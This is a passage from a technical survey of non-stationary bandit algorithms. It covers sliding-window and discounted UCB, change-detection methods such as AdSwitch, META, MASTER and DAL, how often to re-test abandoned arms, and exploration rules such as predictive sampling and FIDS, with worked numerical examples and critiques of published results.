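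With two arms and a million rounds, the recommended settings give 500 blocks of 2,000 rounds and a choice of nine windows: 1, 2, 6, 17, 44, 115, 299, 773 and 2,000. Exp3 picks a window uniformly at random in about 15% of the blocks to learn which one works. Shorter blocks would give it more chances to compare windows, but no window can be longer than its block. For V = 100, the ideal window in the analysis is about 740 rounds, close to one on the list. For V = 1, it is about 15,900 rounds, far above the 2,000-round limit. The method therefore works best when the environment changes a lot.

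Cheung and colleagues derived a regret bound of order V^(1/3) T^(2/3) + T^(3/4) that does not require knowing V. A window chosen without knowing V gives V T^(2/3), which guarantees nothing once V reaches T^(1/3), or 100 in a million rounds. Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2026) report in *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs* that the original proofs for windows, discounting and restarts share a gap, so they do not establish these rates for linear bandits in general. The corrected proofs give V^(1/4) T^(3/4), even when V is known. The analysis of bandit-over-bandit builds on the proof for windows, so it needs the same correction.

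In an earlier simulation, Cheung and colleagues let the rewards of two arms rise and fall in opposite phase over 30,000 to 240,000 rounds. When V was 1 and the agent knew it, sliding-window UCB had about 20% of the regret of Exp3.S. Part of the difference is probably because the noise was small, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the UCB bonus was scaled to it, whereas Exp3.S does not use the noise level. When V grew as T^(1/3) and the agent did not know it, bandit-over-bandit had much lower regret than a window set without knowledge of V.

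### Tests on recommendation data

Chen (2025), in *An Empirical Comparison of Forgetting Mechanisms for UCB-based Algorithms*, concluded that sliding windows were robust but discounting suffered "a fundamental learning failure". The simulations drew their rewards from real data. In one set, the arms were nine groups of users of the film site MovieLens, and the reward was a random rating from the chosen group. In the other, the arms were 80 fashion items from a Japanese shopping site, and the reward was a click. Chen introduced artificial changes by swapping the rewards of the two best arms with those of the two worst, either at four breakpoints or during two gradual transitions. Average regret over 100,000 rounds on the film ratings was as follows.

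| | No change | Four breakpoints | Gradual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain UCB | 4,718 | 5,763 | 5,612 |
| Discounted UCB | 5,289 | 6,377 | 6,126 |
| Sliding-window UCB | 1,525 | 4,299 | 2,473 |

The setup does not support so strong a conclusion. Chen set the window length using the number of changes in the simulation, which a real agent would not know, but did not report the discount factor or search for a good one. Each figure is an average of only three runs, and in the unchanging environment discounted and plain UCB differ by about as much as results vary between runs. On the shopping data, clicks were so rare that neither algorithm learned much, and their regret was nearly identical (2,175 for plain UCB and 2,183 for discounted UCB when nothing changed).

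The windowed algorithm also differed from the one described above in that it kept a separate window of each arm's most recent rewards, however old they were. A neglected arm's data therefore never expired, and its bonus stopped growing once the leader's window was full. This algorithm explores less than standard sliding-window UCB, which may be why it beat plain UCB even when nothing changed. It returns to a neglected arm only if the leader's index falls. In these simulations the best arms always became the worst, so an agent playing one of them would see its rewards drop. No simulation had a neglected arm improve while the leader stayed the same, which is the kind of change that re-testing is meant to detect.

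On the film ratings with breakpoints, Chen got the lowest regret, 2,511, by giving each arm the larger of its discounted and windowed indexes. This combination may have done well by bringing back some re-testing, since the discounted index of a neglected arm keeps growing. On the shopping data with breakpoints, the window alone did better, with a regret of 1,772 against 1,991 for the combination.

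Discounting has done better in recent work on generalized linear bandits, where a curve converts the weighted sum of an arm's features into a mean reward, such as the probability of a click. Because the arms share their weights, playing one football headline also updates the agent's estimate for the others. Wang and colleagues favor discounting because real environments often drift gradually. They improved its regret bound for these bandits from order V^(1/5) T^(4/5) to V^(1/4) T^(3/4). Like most earlier methods, theirs reprocesses its stored observations in every round.

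*Nonstationary Generalized Linear Bandits with Discounted Online Mirror Descent* (Lee and Oh, 2026) removes this burden with an algorithm that stores only its current estimate of the weights and a matrix summarizing how much recent plays have revealed about each combination of features. In each round, the algorithm first shrinks the matrix by the discount factor, except for a small constant part. It then adjusts the estimate toward the latest reward, with smaller changes in directions where the matrix records a lot of information, and adds the new observation to the matrix. An arm's bonus is large if its features point in a direction that recent plays have barely covered. Memory and computing time per round stay constant however long the run is, and the regret under drift is of the same order as for Wang and colleagues' method.

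In simulations with 5,000 rounds, five features and 30 new arms in every round, Lee and Oh's algorithm had lower regret than every alternative tested, both under drift and with one breakpoint. The comparison was not entirely even, because some rivals ran only in approximate form and one was used outside the setting its guarantee covers. At the breakpoint, all the weights changed sign, so arms that had looked good became bad immediately. As in the film simulations, the agent could detect the change from the arms it was already choosing.

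### Re-testing as a by-product

Discounting and sliding windows track the current means by estimating them from recent rewards, and their formulas do not represent what might happen later. The agent re-tests arms because it sees only the rewards of the arms it plays, so as it forgets old observations it has less and less evidence about the others. If it saw every arm's reward in every round, it could use the same window without an exploration bonus and would have no reason to play an arm that looked worse.

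The amount of re-testing therefore doesn't depend on how much it is worth. In Zhang's example above, where the poorer of two arms may jump ahead, testing that arm once in 1,000 rounds lost about 250 over a million rounds without a jump. Discounted UCB with γ = 0.999 would play it in about one round in ten and lose about 25,000. It would play the arm this often mostly because its bonus allows for noise, which this example does not have, and it would do so even if a jump were impossible.

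## Detecting changes and re-testing abandoned arms

Discounting and sliding windows discard old observations at a constant rate, whether or not anything has changed. An agent can instead keep all its observations until it has evidence of a change, and then start over. If the arm in use gets worse, the agent's rewards drop at once. But an abandoned arm can improve without affecting those rewards, so the agent has to play it again to find out.

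A good stationary algorithm makes changes harder to detect. It keeps its regret low by quickly settling on the best arm and rarely playing the others, so it collects very little data on the arms that might become better (Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2025, *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs*). The agent therefore has to schedule some re-tests.

### How often to test

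Suppose the unused arm's mean reward is 0.1 below that of the arm in use, and every 10,000 rounds, on average, it jumps to 0.1 above. Rewards between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the average reward over 100 pulls has a standard error of at most 0.05. If the agent already knows the mean of the arm in use, it can identify the better arm by pulling the other one 100 times, with an error rate of about 2%. In general, a test for a gap of g takes about 1/g² pulls.

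Testing an arm that is still behind loses 100 × 0.1 = 10. If the agent tests every H rounds, that is 10/H per round. A jump falls on average halfway between two tests, so the agent misses it for about H/2 rounds and loses 0.1 in each of them. Spread over the 10,000 rounds between jumps, this delay costs H/200,000 per round. The total loss is

10/H + H/200,000,

which is smallest when H is about 1,400.

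| Rounds between tests | Loss from testing | Loss from delay | Total per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.020 | 0.0025 | 0.023 |
| 1,414 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| 5,000 | 0.002 | 0.025 | 0.027 |

For a gap of g and M rounds between jumps, the best interval between tests is √(2M)/g, and the loss is √(2/M) per round. The loss doesn't depend on the gap, because a smaller gap requires a longer test but reduces the loss from each test pull and each missed round. Over T rounds with T/M jumps, the total loss is √(2T × number of jumps). This has the same form as the minimax rate √(KST) for S stretches, so well-timed tests are enough to reach that rate, at least when the agent knows g and M.

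The agent usually knows neither the gap nor M. For a gap of 0.4, the best plan is a 6-pull test every 350 rounds, and for a gap of 0.05 it is a 400-pull test every 2,800 rounds. To handle any gap, the agent therefore needs tests of many lengths, with the interval between tests of each length proportional to the square root of that length. It also has to infer M from its observations during the run.

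### Learners that set their own schedule

AdSwitch, the 2018 algorithm by Auer, Gajane and Ortner mentioned above, reaches the optimal rate without knowing the number of changes. As Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić (2022) describe in *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits*, AdSwitch sorts the arms into a good set and a bad set. All arms start in the good set, and the agent plays the arms in that set in turn. Once the rewards show with high probability that an arm is not the best, the agent moves it to the bad set and re-tests it from time to time. When the agent detects a change in the rewards, it erases its record and puts every arm back in the good set.

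Some of these restarts are unnecessary. Suppose headline A always has a click rate of 0.6, while B's rate alternates between 0.1 and 0.5, changing a thousand times. The agent should always show A. But with two arms and a million rounds, √(KST) rises from about 1,400 for a single stretch to about 45,000 for a thousand.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues modified AdSwitch so that its regret bound depends only on changes in which arm is best. Their algorithm, ArmSwitch, restarts only when the good set is empty. By then every arm has lost to some other arm since the last restart, so the best arm has almost certainly changed. B's movements never empty the set, because A always stays in it.

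Since rewards may now change without a restart, ArmSwitch can't just compare the arms' average rewards. If the agent showed B on holidays and A on ordinary days, B would look better than it is. In each round, ArmSwitch picks at random, with known probabilities, among the good arms and any bad arms it is testing. It then compares two arms' total rewards, adjusted for those probabilities, over a period when it could have picked either.

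For each ε = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, ArmSwitch starts a test of a bad arm with probability ε√(s/(KT)) per round, where s is one more than the number of restarts so far. Each test takes about 1/ε² pulls. The agent in effect uses its own restarts to estimate how often the environment changes. With two arms and a million rounds, a 64-pull test begins about every 11,300 rounds at first, and about every 1,130 rounds when s reaches 100. A hundred stretches in a million rounds average 10,000 rounds each, and the formula √(2M)/g also gives about 1,130 for M = 10,000 and a gap g of 1/8.

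Even a change of the best arm may be too brief or too small to matter. Suk and Kpotufe call an arm safe until, over some interval of n rounds, it has lost at least √(Kn) in total relative to each round's best arm. A significant shift occurs as soon as every arm has become unsafe since the previous shift. With two arms, an arm that stays 0.1 behind the best becomes unsafe after 200 rounds, and one that stays 0.01 behind becomes unsafe after 20,000.

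Suppose B overtakes A by 0.1 for 150 rounds and then falls back. An agent that stays with A loses 15. An agent that starts learning from scratch when B overtakes can't guarantee a much smaller loss, since √(Kn) is about 17 for two arms and 150 rounds. The agent therefore has little to gain by responding, even if it could detect the change at once.

Suk and Kpotufe's algorithm, META, plays a random arm from those it has not eliminated. To find out whether an eliminated arm has improved, it schedules replays, which are short runs in which it can choose any arm again. For each length m = 2, 4, 8 and so on, a replay of that length begins with probability 1/√(mt) in the t-th round after a restart. When t is 10,000, replays of length 128 begin about every 1,130 rounds and replays of length 8 about every 280. After a million rounds without a restart, the intervals are ten times as long. Because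 the replays begin at random, no pattern of changes set in advance can reliably fall between them.

A replay of length m loses at most about √(Km), ignoring logarithmic factors. Multiplying this by the probability 1/√(mt) gives an expected loss of √(K/t) per round, regardless of the replay's length. Over T rounds without a significant shift, each length adds about 2√(KT).

Without knowing the number of changes or the variation budget, META reaches the optimal rate for both, up to logarithmic factors. In the main theorem the factor is log³T, which is about 2,600 for a million rounds, enough to make the bound larger than T. A sharper version in the same paper reduces the factor to about 38 for two arms, apart from an unspecified constant. According to Huang and colleagues, AdSwitch takes a lot of computation, and in earlier experiments it did worse than algorithms that ignore change.

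### MASTER

AdSwitch, ArmSwitch and META are designed for bandits with separate arms. *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) introduced a general method, MASTER, which adds change detection to an existing algorithm for stationary environments. That algorithm must supply an optimistic estimate of the best available reward, as UCB does. MASTER achieves the optimal rates for several kinds of bandit and some decision processes, again without prior knowledge of how much the environment changes.

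MASTER divides the run into blocks and schedules copies of the stationary algorithm at many time scales. In a block of 2²⁰ (about a million) rounds, one copy covers the whole block. The block is also divided into 1,024 slots of 1,024 rounds, and each slot gets its own copy with probability about 1/32. There are similar slots for every other power of two. In each round, the shortest copy scheduled for that round picks the arm and learns from the reward, while the others pause. A short copy starts with no data, so it tries all the arms again and can detect a large change quickly. Longer copies are meant to detect smaller changes.

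Two tests compare the copies' estimates with the rewards:

- Test 1 looks for improvements. It restarts the learner if a copy has earned much more on average than the lowest optimistic estimate made since the block began.
- Test 2 looks for deterioration. It restarts the learner if the average reward since the block began is much lower than the optimistic estimates.

How much counts as "much" is the weak point. In Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, the threshold for Test 1 works out to at least

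54 (log₂T + 1) log(T/δ) / √T,

where δ is the allowed probability of failure. For a million rounds this is more than 15, even with δ close to 1. But rewards and estimates are between 0 and 1, so they can't differ by more than 1, and the test can never trigger a restart. Gerogiannis and colleagues calculate that a run would need at least 1.24 billion rounds, or 143 billion with the settings that Wei and Luo propose for two arms. The first figure is the limit for Test 1. Test 2 has a threshold one third as high, so in the most favorable case it could trigger a restart from about 80 million rounds.

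The regret bound has a similar problem. With its constants and logarithms included, it exceeds T until T reaches about 4 × 10¹⁴. Over a million rounds, for example, it only limits the loss to 1.4 billion, although no agent could lose more than a million.

Gerogiannis and colleagues also ran MASTER on five arms for 100,000 rounds, with the number of changes ranging from about 10 to 3,000. It detected no changes in any setting, and its regret was close to that of an algorithm that restarted at random about once every 20 rounds. This is expected given the thresholds, because without working tests MASTER only switches between copies at random.

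More recently, Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026), in *DARLING*, report an error in the proof itself, in the step that estimates how long a suitable copy takes to start after a change. MASTER decides by independent coin flips which slots get a copy. The proof assumes that the block has not yet ended but still uses the original probabilities for these flips. That is wrong because a copy can end the block by triggering a restart, so knowing that the block is still running can change those probabilities. The bound may still be true, but it currently lacks a valid proof, and Gerogiannis et al. doubt that there is an easy repair. These critics propose a competing method, but anyone can check the arithmetic about the thresholds.

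### Detecting the change directly

The competing methods test for changes in the rewards themselves, using quickest change detection. This branch of statistics looks for rules that raise an alarm soon after a stream of data changes, while rarely raising one when nothing has changed. A common choice is the generalized likelihood ratio test. For n rewards from one arm, it considers every way of splitting them into an earlier part of k rewards and a later part, and computes

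k × kl(earlier mean, overall mean) + (n − k) × kl(later mean, overall mean).

Here kl is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the overall mean fits each part. The test raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold for any split.

Suppose an arm has averaged 0.5 over 10,000 pulls and then drops to 0.4. In a run of a million rounds, an agent using the threshold from the experiments in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) detects the drop after about 1,200 more pulls. This is far more than the 100 assumed earlier, because the agent repeats the test after every reward and needs a low risk of a false alarm over the whole run. If re-testing an abandoned arm took 1,000 pulls, the best interval between tests would rise from 1,400 to about 4,500 rounds, and the loss from 0.014 to 0.045 per round.

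A detector can't find changes in abandoned arms without new rewards from them. Huang and colleagues therefore combine three parts: a stationary algorithm, a detector, and a schedule that forces the agent to play every arm at regular intervals. When the detector finds a change in any arm, the agent starts learning afresh on all of them. It doesn't first check whether the best arm has changed, because that would take about as much data as relearning. Restarting is reasonable when changes are occasional, but if a poor arm keeps fluctuating, as headline B does above, the agent may restart repeatedly for no benefit.

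In the 2024 experiments with five arms, such a combination detected far more changes than MASTER did, but its success depended on the kind of change. In one set of runs, a random selection of arms moved up or down by 0.1 to 0.4 at each breakpoint. With ten breakpoints, the learner reported 8.3 changes on average. In the other set, only the worst arm changed, jumping ahead of the best by 0.005 to 0.05, and the learner reported just 1.2 changes. These jumps were harder to detect because the learner had little reason to play the worst arm and because the arm's new lead was small.

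Versions without forced plays had even lower regret in these experiments. In the second set, this was probably because the arms were so close together that UCB kept playing several of them anyway. An agent may still need to re-test arms when the gaps between them are large.

The 2026 successor, Detection Augmented Learning (DAL), extends the combination to nine kinds of bandit. When arms share features, the agent can monitor a small set of arms and still detect changes in the others. As in ArmSwitch, the forced plays become more frequent with each restart. In simulations of 50,000 rounds, DAL had lower regret than its competitors under both abrupt and gradual change.

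These results provide little evidence about detecting improvements in abandoned arms. For the linear bandits, DAL monitored ten arms, and before the first restart its schedule puts successive sets of forced plays about 166,000 rounds apart, which is longer than the whole run. The version used in the experiments compensated by also monitoring rewards from ordinary play. This usually sufficed because every breakpoint redrew all the weights, which tended to change the rewards of the arm in use as well.

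In a separate experiment with DAL, the detector could use only the forced plays. When the agent played the monitored arms in a fixed order, it detected 13.1 of 15.7 changes in a million rounds, with an average delay of 7,500 rounds. When it instead favored arms whose recent rewards showed more evidence of a change, while still playing every monitored arm regularly, it detected 13.9 changes with an average delay of 3,300 rounds, and regret fell by 13%. In runs of 50,000 rounds, favoring these arms also shortened the delay but hardly changed regret.

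DAL's guarantee requires changes that are large enough to detect and far enough apart. *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (2026) describes such assumptions as typical of methods that restart after detecting a change, whereas META does not need them. Drift violates them because there may be no period without change. Nevertheless, in a test with slow drift and yes-or-no rewards, a discounting algorithm had 3.4 times as much regret as DAL. When the drift was fast, the discounting algorithm did better, probably because DAL's estimates went out of date before it had enough evidence to restart.

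### When an agent can stop testing

An agent can safely drop an arm for good if it knows that the arm can't catch up. For noiseless rewards and a known variation budget V, Zhang's rule is to ignore any arm that starts more than 2V behind the best. No arm's mean can move by more than V over the whole run, so such an arm can never overtake the best one. Without a bound of this kind, an arm may improve after any number of poor results, so the agent has to keep testing it.

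Not knowing the budget can increase regret substantially. If noiseless rewards never change, an agent that knows this needs to play each arm only once. An agent that doesn't know has to keep checking, and Zhang proves that no single policy can match the best rate for every budget. In the worst case, not knowing the budget increases regret by a factor of order (T/K)^(1/4). This is consistent with the optimality of AdSwitch and META, which applies to the worst case with noisy rewards. With noise, regret can be of order √(KT) even if the environment never changes, and the tests add no more than that order.

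More testing is not always safer. In Zhang's earlier example with two arms and a million rounds, testing the poorer arm more than about once every 1,000 rounds increases the loss if nothing changes and improves the worst-case guarantee by at most a constant factor.

An optimal learner of this kind therefore plays the arm that currently looks best in most rounds and re-tests the others only as often as it needs to keep track of which arm is best. With a gap of 0.1 and a change every 10,000 rounds, it spends about 7% of its rounds on tests. With a change every million rounds, the share falls to 0.7%, but it stays above zero as long as an abandoned arm might still overtake the current one.

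## How much exploring is worth when information goes out of date

The learners described so far have to guard against any pattern of change within some limit. An agent that knows the probabilities of change can be more selective about which tests to run, because it can compare the reward it gives up on a test with the reward it expects to gain from the result before that result goes out of date.

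### How long a finding stays useful

Suppose the agent discounts future rewards by a factor γ per round, and a fact it has learned expires with probability q per round. The fact still holds k rounds later with probability (1 − q)^k, and a reward that far ahead has weight γ^k. Counting the current round, the fact is therefore useful for

1 + γ(1 − q) + γ²(1 − q)² + … = 1/(1 − γ(1 − q))

discounted rounds. With γ = 0.99, that is 100 rounds for a fact that never expires, about 50 for q = 0.01 and about 9 for q = 0.1. If knowing the better of two headlines adds 0.1 clicks per round, the knowledge is worth 10, 5 or 0.9 clicks. A test that loses 3 clicks would pay off in the first two cases but not in the last.

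Change can encourage exploration as well as discourage it, because it makes the agent uncertain again about arms it has already tested. A small example shows both effects. A safe arm always gives a reward of 0.5. A risky arm gives 1 in every round while it is good and 0 while it is bad, so one play reveals its state. In each round, with probability q, a new risky arm replaces the old one without notice, and one in ten of these arms is good. Playing an unknown risky arm gives 0.4 less on average than playing the safe arm, and the agent can make up this loss only by staying with a good arm while it lasts. With γ = 0.99, the best policy is as follows.

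| Chance of replacement per round | Discounted rounds a finding lasts | Net gain from testing at the start | Next test after a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4.55 | never |
| 0.001 | 91 | 4.2 | after 197 rounds |
| 0.01 | 50 | 3.0 | after 57 rounds |
| 0.05 | 17 | 1.0 | after 33 rounds |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.02 | after 54 rounds |
| 0.2 | 5 | −0.23 | never |

The net gain is the value of testing at once and then acting optimally, minus the value of always playing the safe arm. It falls steadily as the probability of replacement, q, rises, but the frequency of tests first rises and then falls. If nothing changes, the agent never needs a second test. At q = 0.001, it waits nearly 200 rounds after a bad result because the same bad arm is probably still there. At q = 0.1, a good arm lasts so briefly that the agent tests only when it is almost certain the bad one has been replaced. Above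 about q = 0.102, it should never test.

Tests should become more frequent as changes do, but only while a finding stays valid long enough to make up for the reward lost by testing. The formula derived earlier for the best interval between tests, √(2M)/g, does not include this limit.

### A seller with two ways of experimenting

*Optimal Experimentation in a Changing Environment* (Keller and Rady, 1999) studies the same problem for a monopolist that learns about demand from its own sales. The demand curve is unknown and changes at random. The monopolist maximizes discounted profits over an infinite horizon in continuous time, and may give up some profit now to learn which curve currently applies.

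Keller and Rady found that the monopolist's optimal policy falls into one of two regimes, depending on the discount rate and the rates at which demand switches. In one, the monopolist experiments to an extreme degree and tracks the demand curve well. In the other, it experiments moderately, tracks the curve poorly, and eventually stops using part of its range of actions permanently. A slight change in the discount or switching rates can make the optimal policy jump from one regime to the other.

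A simple example shows how such a trap can arise. Suppose that at price p a shop sells 20 − 2p units under demand curve A and 14 − p under curve B, plus random noise. Production costs nothing, and demand switches between the curves at the same rate in each direction. The best price is 5 under A and 7 under B. At a price of 6 the shop expects to sell 8 units under either curve, so it cannot tell from its sales which curve applies.

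Suppose the shop always charges the price with the highest expected profit under its current beliefs. If it considers both curves equally likely, it charges about 5.67. As it becomes more confident in B, it raises its price toward 6, which it would charge if it gave B a probability of 2/3. But its sales become less informative as the price approaches 6, and its belief drifts back toward 1/2 because demand may have switched again. If the shop adjusts its price continuously, this drift keeps the price from ever rising above 6, although 7 is the best price half the time.

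A shop that looks ahead can give up some expected profit to learn more by setting a price further from 6. The profit it gives up grows with the square of the distance from the price with the highest immediate expected profit, and the information it gains grows with the square of the distance from 6. If information is worth little, the shop should move only slightly from the price that is best for immediate profit. Above a certain value of information, each further step away from 6 gains more than it loses, so the shop should charge the most extreme price it can. Here too, a small change in the value of information can greatly change the price the shop should charge.

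The result for competing firms is closer to the table above. Two firms that sell similar products can learn about demand by charging different prices. Keller and Rady found in *Market experimentation in a dynamic differentiated-goods duopoly* (1999) that firms are most likely to do this when their environment changes moderately often. If information has little value, both firms charge the price they would charge if they ignored the future. Later work on pricing uses methods like those in the previous two sections. Keskin and Zeevi (2015) construct one policy that gradually discounts old sales data, for when demand changes smoothly, and another that repeatedly tests whether demand has shifted, for when it changes suddenly.

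### Why Thompson sampling explores too much

Thompson sampling plays each arm with the probability that it is currently the best, without accounting for how long the agent could use what it learns. Yueyang Liu, Xu Kuang and Benjamin Van Roy show in *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* how much reward an agent can lose as a result.

In one example, an agent chooses between two coins and earns a dollar for heads. A steady coin lands heads 99% of the time. A changing coin lands either always heads or always tails, with equal probability, and in each round a new one replaces it with probability 0.99. Thompson sampling draws 0.99 for the steady coin. About half the time it draws 1 for the changing coin and tosses it, but that coin lands heads about half the time. The agent therefore earns about 75 cents per round on average, when it could earn 99 cents by always tossing the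 steady coin.

The toss reveals the changing coin's bias, but that coin will almost certainly be gone by the next round. With q = 0.99 and γ = 0.99, the formula above gives 1.01 discounted rounds, so this information has almost no use beyond the toss itself.

More coins make the problem worse. Suppose there are hundreds of changing coins and only 1% of them land heads. In nearly every round, Thompson sampling draws a 1 for at least one of them and tosses that coin, which usually lands tails. With 500 coins in all, the agent earns about 1.7 cents per round.

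Discounting, sliding windows and change detection don't stop Thompson sampling from exploring too much. The paper points out that they are meant to improve the estimate of the present, but in the coin example even an agent with exact beliefs explores too much.

### Predictive sampling

Liu and colleagues' alternative, predictive sampling, changes what the agent draws at random. In each round the agent takes three steps:

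1. From its current beliefs, it draws a whole sequence of future rewards for all the arms.
2. Assuming that this sequence is the true future, it computes each arm's expected reward in the present round.
3. It plays the arm with the highest expected reward.

If the environment never changes, an endless sequence of rewards reveals every arm's mean. The second step then amounts to sampling the means themselves, so predictive sampling behaves exactly like Thompson sampling. In a changing environment, future rewards carry less information about an arm's present mean. The expected reward computed in the second step therefore stays closer to the agent's current estimate, and a lucky draw is less likely to make the agent play an inferior arm.

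Suppose, in the example with two coins, that the agent has drawn a future in which the changing coin lands heads in the next round. This raises the probability that it would land heads now from 0.5 to at most about 0.505. The steady coin's 0.99 is always higher, so the agent always tosses the steady coin.

For a general replacement probability q, the figure of 0.505 becomes 1 − q/2 if the agent has not tossed the changing coin for a long time. Suppose the steady coin lands heads 90% of the time. Predictive sampling then tosses the changing coin about half the time if q is below 0.2, and never if q is above 0.2. This is an improvement but still not optimal. At q = 0.15, tossing the changing coin loses 0.4 on average, and staying with it if it proves good recovers only about 0.17, even without discounting. An optimal agent would stop exploring once q exceeds about 0.11.

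The regret bound for predictive sampling grows with √(TΔ), where Δ is the total information that helps to predict future rewards. Information about an arm's present state adds nothing to Δ if that state will not affect later rewards. In the paper's simulations, predictive sampling did better than Thompson sampling in every changing environment. The agent can compute the rule exactly for some arms with normally distributed rewards, but more complex models require approximations.

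### How predictable the best arm is

Thompson sampling still has a useful guarantee if the best arm is fairly predictable. The relevant measure is entropy. A random quantity that takes the value x with probability P(x) has entropy −Σ P(x) log P(x), which is zero if the agent can predict it with certainty. The entropy rate H of the best-arm sequence is the entropy of the whole sequence divided by the number of rounds. Min and Russo proved that, for any agent,

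regret per round ≤ √(Γ × H).

Here Γ is the agent's highest information ratio over all rounds. The information ratio is the square of the expected regret in a round divided by the information the agent gains in that round about the current best arm.

The proof starts from the definition of Γ, which implies that the regret in each round is at most √(Γ × information gained). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the total regret over T rounds is then at most √(ΓT × total information gained). The agent cannot learn more about the sequence of best arms than its entropy, TH, so the total regret is at most T√(ΓH). Dividing by T gives the bound.

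For Thompson sampling with K separate arms, Γ is at most 2σ²K, where σ measures the spread of the rewards and is at most 1/2 for rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose there are two arms, and the best one changes with probability 0.0001 per round. The entropy rate is about 0.001, so the regret is at most 0.032 per round, or 32,000 over a million rounds. The best arm changes about 100 times in those million rounds, so the earlier formula √(KST) gives about 14,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

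Unlike a count of changes, the entropy rate depends on how predictable the changes are. If one headline is always best by day and another by night, and the site knows this, the entropy is zero no matter how many days the run lasts. A change also doesn't affect the entropy rate if the best arm stays the same, as in the simulations by Min and Russo described at the start.

Min and Russo give an example from a Yahoo news page. The site chose among up to 25 articles at a time, and each stayed available for 17.9 hours on average. If all 25 slots are full and articles leave at random times, a new article appears about every 43 minutes. But most new articles are no better than the current best, so by their formula the best article changes only about every 10 hours. An agent that restarted its learning with every new article would do so far too often.

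In some environments no agent can do much better than the bound, but in others the bound is very loose, because an unpredictable best arm need not lead to high regret. With the steady coin at 0.99, the best coin is almost as hard to predict as a fair coin toss, and the bound for Thompson sampling is about 83 cents per round. Yet an agent that always tosses the steady coin loses only half a cent per round compared with a perfect tracker.

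When an environment changes too fast to track, Min and Russo let the agent aim for a simpler sequence of arms, a strategy they call satisficing. One such sequence stays with an arm until its mean falls more than a tolerance D below the best arm's, then switches to the best arm. With D = 0.02, this sequence never leaves the steady coin after reaching it, because the changing coin is never ahead by more than 0.01.

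The agent then plays each arm with the probability that the simpler sequence would use it. In the coin example, it soon stops tossing the changing coin. Min and Russo bound its regret relative to the simpler sequence by a similar formula, which depends on how much the agent has to learn about the environment to follow that sequence. This approach deals with excessive exploration but requires choosing a suitable target. With a large D, the agent may ignore changes it could have used.

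### Looking for information about future best arms

Exploration can also be too narrow. Thompson sampling never plays an arm that it knows is not the best at the moment, even if the arm's reward would reveal what will be best later. Song, Russo and Pacchiano (2026), in *Future Information-Directed Sampling for Bayesian Nonstationary Bandits*, propose a rule, FIDS for short, that values such information directly. In each round the agent chooses the probabilities of playing the K arms so as to maximize

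expected reward now + σ√(2K × expected information about future best arms).

The information term in FIDS is how much the agent expects the next reward to reduce the entropy of the sequence of best arms, from the next round to the end of the run. An older method, information-directed sampling, uses information about the current best arm instead. FIDS always has an optimal choice that splits the probability between at most two arms. Song and colleagues proved a regret bound for FIDS that is twice the corresponding bound for Thompson sampling. Its worst-case guarantee is therefore weaker, and any advantage has to come from particular environments.

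In one of their examples, the past has no bearing on the future. In each round, independently of all others, the mean rewards of arms 1 and 2 are either 0.4 and 0.2 or 0.3 and 0.4, with equal probability. On average, arm 1 pays 0.35 and arm 2 pays 0.30. Since no reward contains information about later rounds, the information term is zero, and FIDS always plays arm 1, which is optimal. The results per round are:

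| Method | Chance of playing arm 1 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 0.5 | 0.325 |
| Information-directed sampling | 0.588 | 0.3294 |
| FIDS | 1 | 0.35 |

A policy that always played the current best arm would earn 0.4 per round. No learner can close the remaining gap of 0.05, because the mean rewards have already changed by the time it sees a reward.

The opposite case has six arms and 100 rounds, with one breakpoint after round 50. In the first half, one of arms 1 to 5 has a mean reward of 0.9 and the other four have 0.4. Arm 6 has a mean of k/7, where k is the number of the arm that will be best in the second half. Its mean is at most 6/7, so arm 6 is never the best in the first half. In the second half, arm k has a mean of 3 and the others have 0.5. The agent knows these rules, but not the value of k or which arm starts with a mean of 0.9.

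Thompson sampling never plays arm 6 in the first half, because arm 6 has zero probability of being the best arm at that time. It therefore has to find the new best arm after the breakpoint. Even an efficient search that tries the arms one by one makes 2.5 wrong choices on average and loses 2.5 on each, for a total loss of about 6.

An agent can avoid most of this loss by playing arm 6 early. Once it knows the current best arm, each play of arm 6 loses 0.4 on average, so four plays lose 1.6. Because rewards in the first half have a standard deviation of 0.1, four plays identify the later best arm about 87% of the time. In simulations by Song and colleagues, FIDS took longer than the other methods to find the best arm in the first half because it spent some rounds on arm 6. After the breakpoint, it found the new best arm almost immediately and had nearly zero regret.

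FIDS can also overvalue information. Its information term depends on how much the agent learns about which arm will be best, but not on how much better that arm will be. If the best arm in the second half gave a reward of only 0.51, four plays of arm 6 would provide just as much information by this measure, but the agent could gain at most 0.5 from it over 50 rounds.

### A trained version

The exact rule is rarely practical. The agent has to know the law by which the environment changes, and the number of possible best-arm sequences grows exponentially with the number of rounds left. With six arms and 50 rounds left, there are about 8 × 10³⁸ sequences. Song and colleagues therefore trained a neural network based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to supply the necessary estimates. They trained it on many sample environments, each with a record of all rewards and best arms.

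The network uses the history of a run to predict each arm's next reward and the best arms in the next k rounds. To estimate what the agent would learn from an arm, the program draws 16 possible rewards for it and adds each in turn to the history. It then measures how much more certain the network's predictions of the best arms become on average. These estimates replace the exact quantities in the FIDS formula.

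One test used three arms and 50 independent pairs of rounds. In the first round of each pair, either arm 1 or arm 2 paid 1. Arm 3 paid 1/2, 1/4 or 1/6, which revealed whether arm 1, 2 or 3 would be the only one to pay in the second round. The trained agent learned to play arm 3 first and then the arm it indicated. This earns about 1.31 per pair on average, against 0.83 for guessing in both rounds. The agents trained to imitate Thompson sampling or information-directed sampling did not learn to use arm 3.

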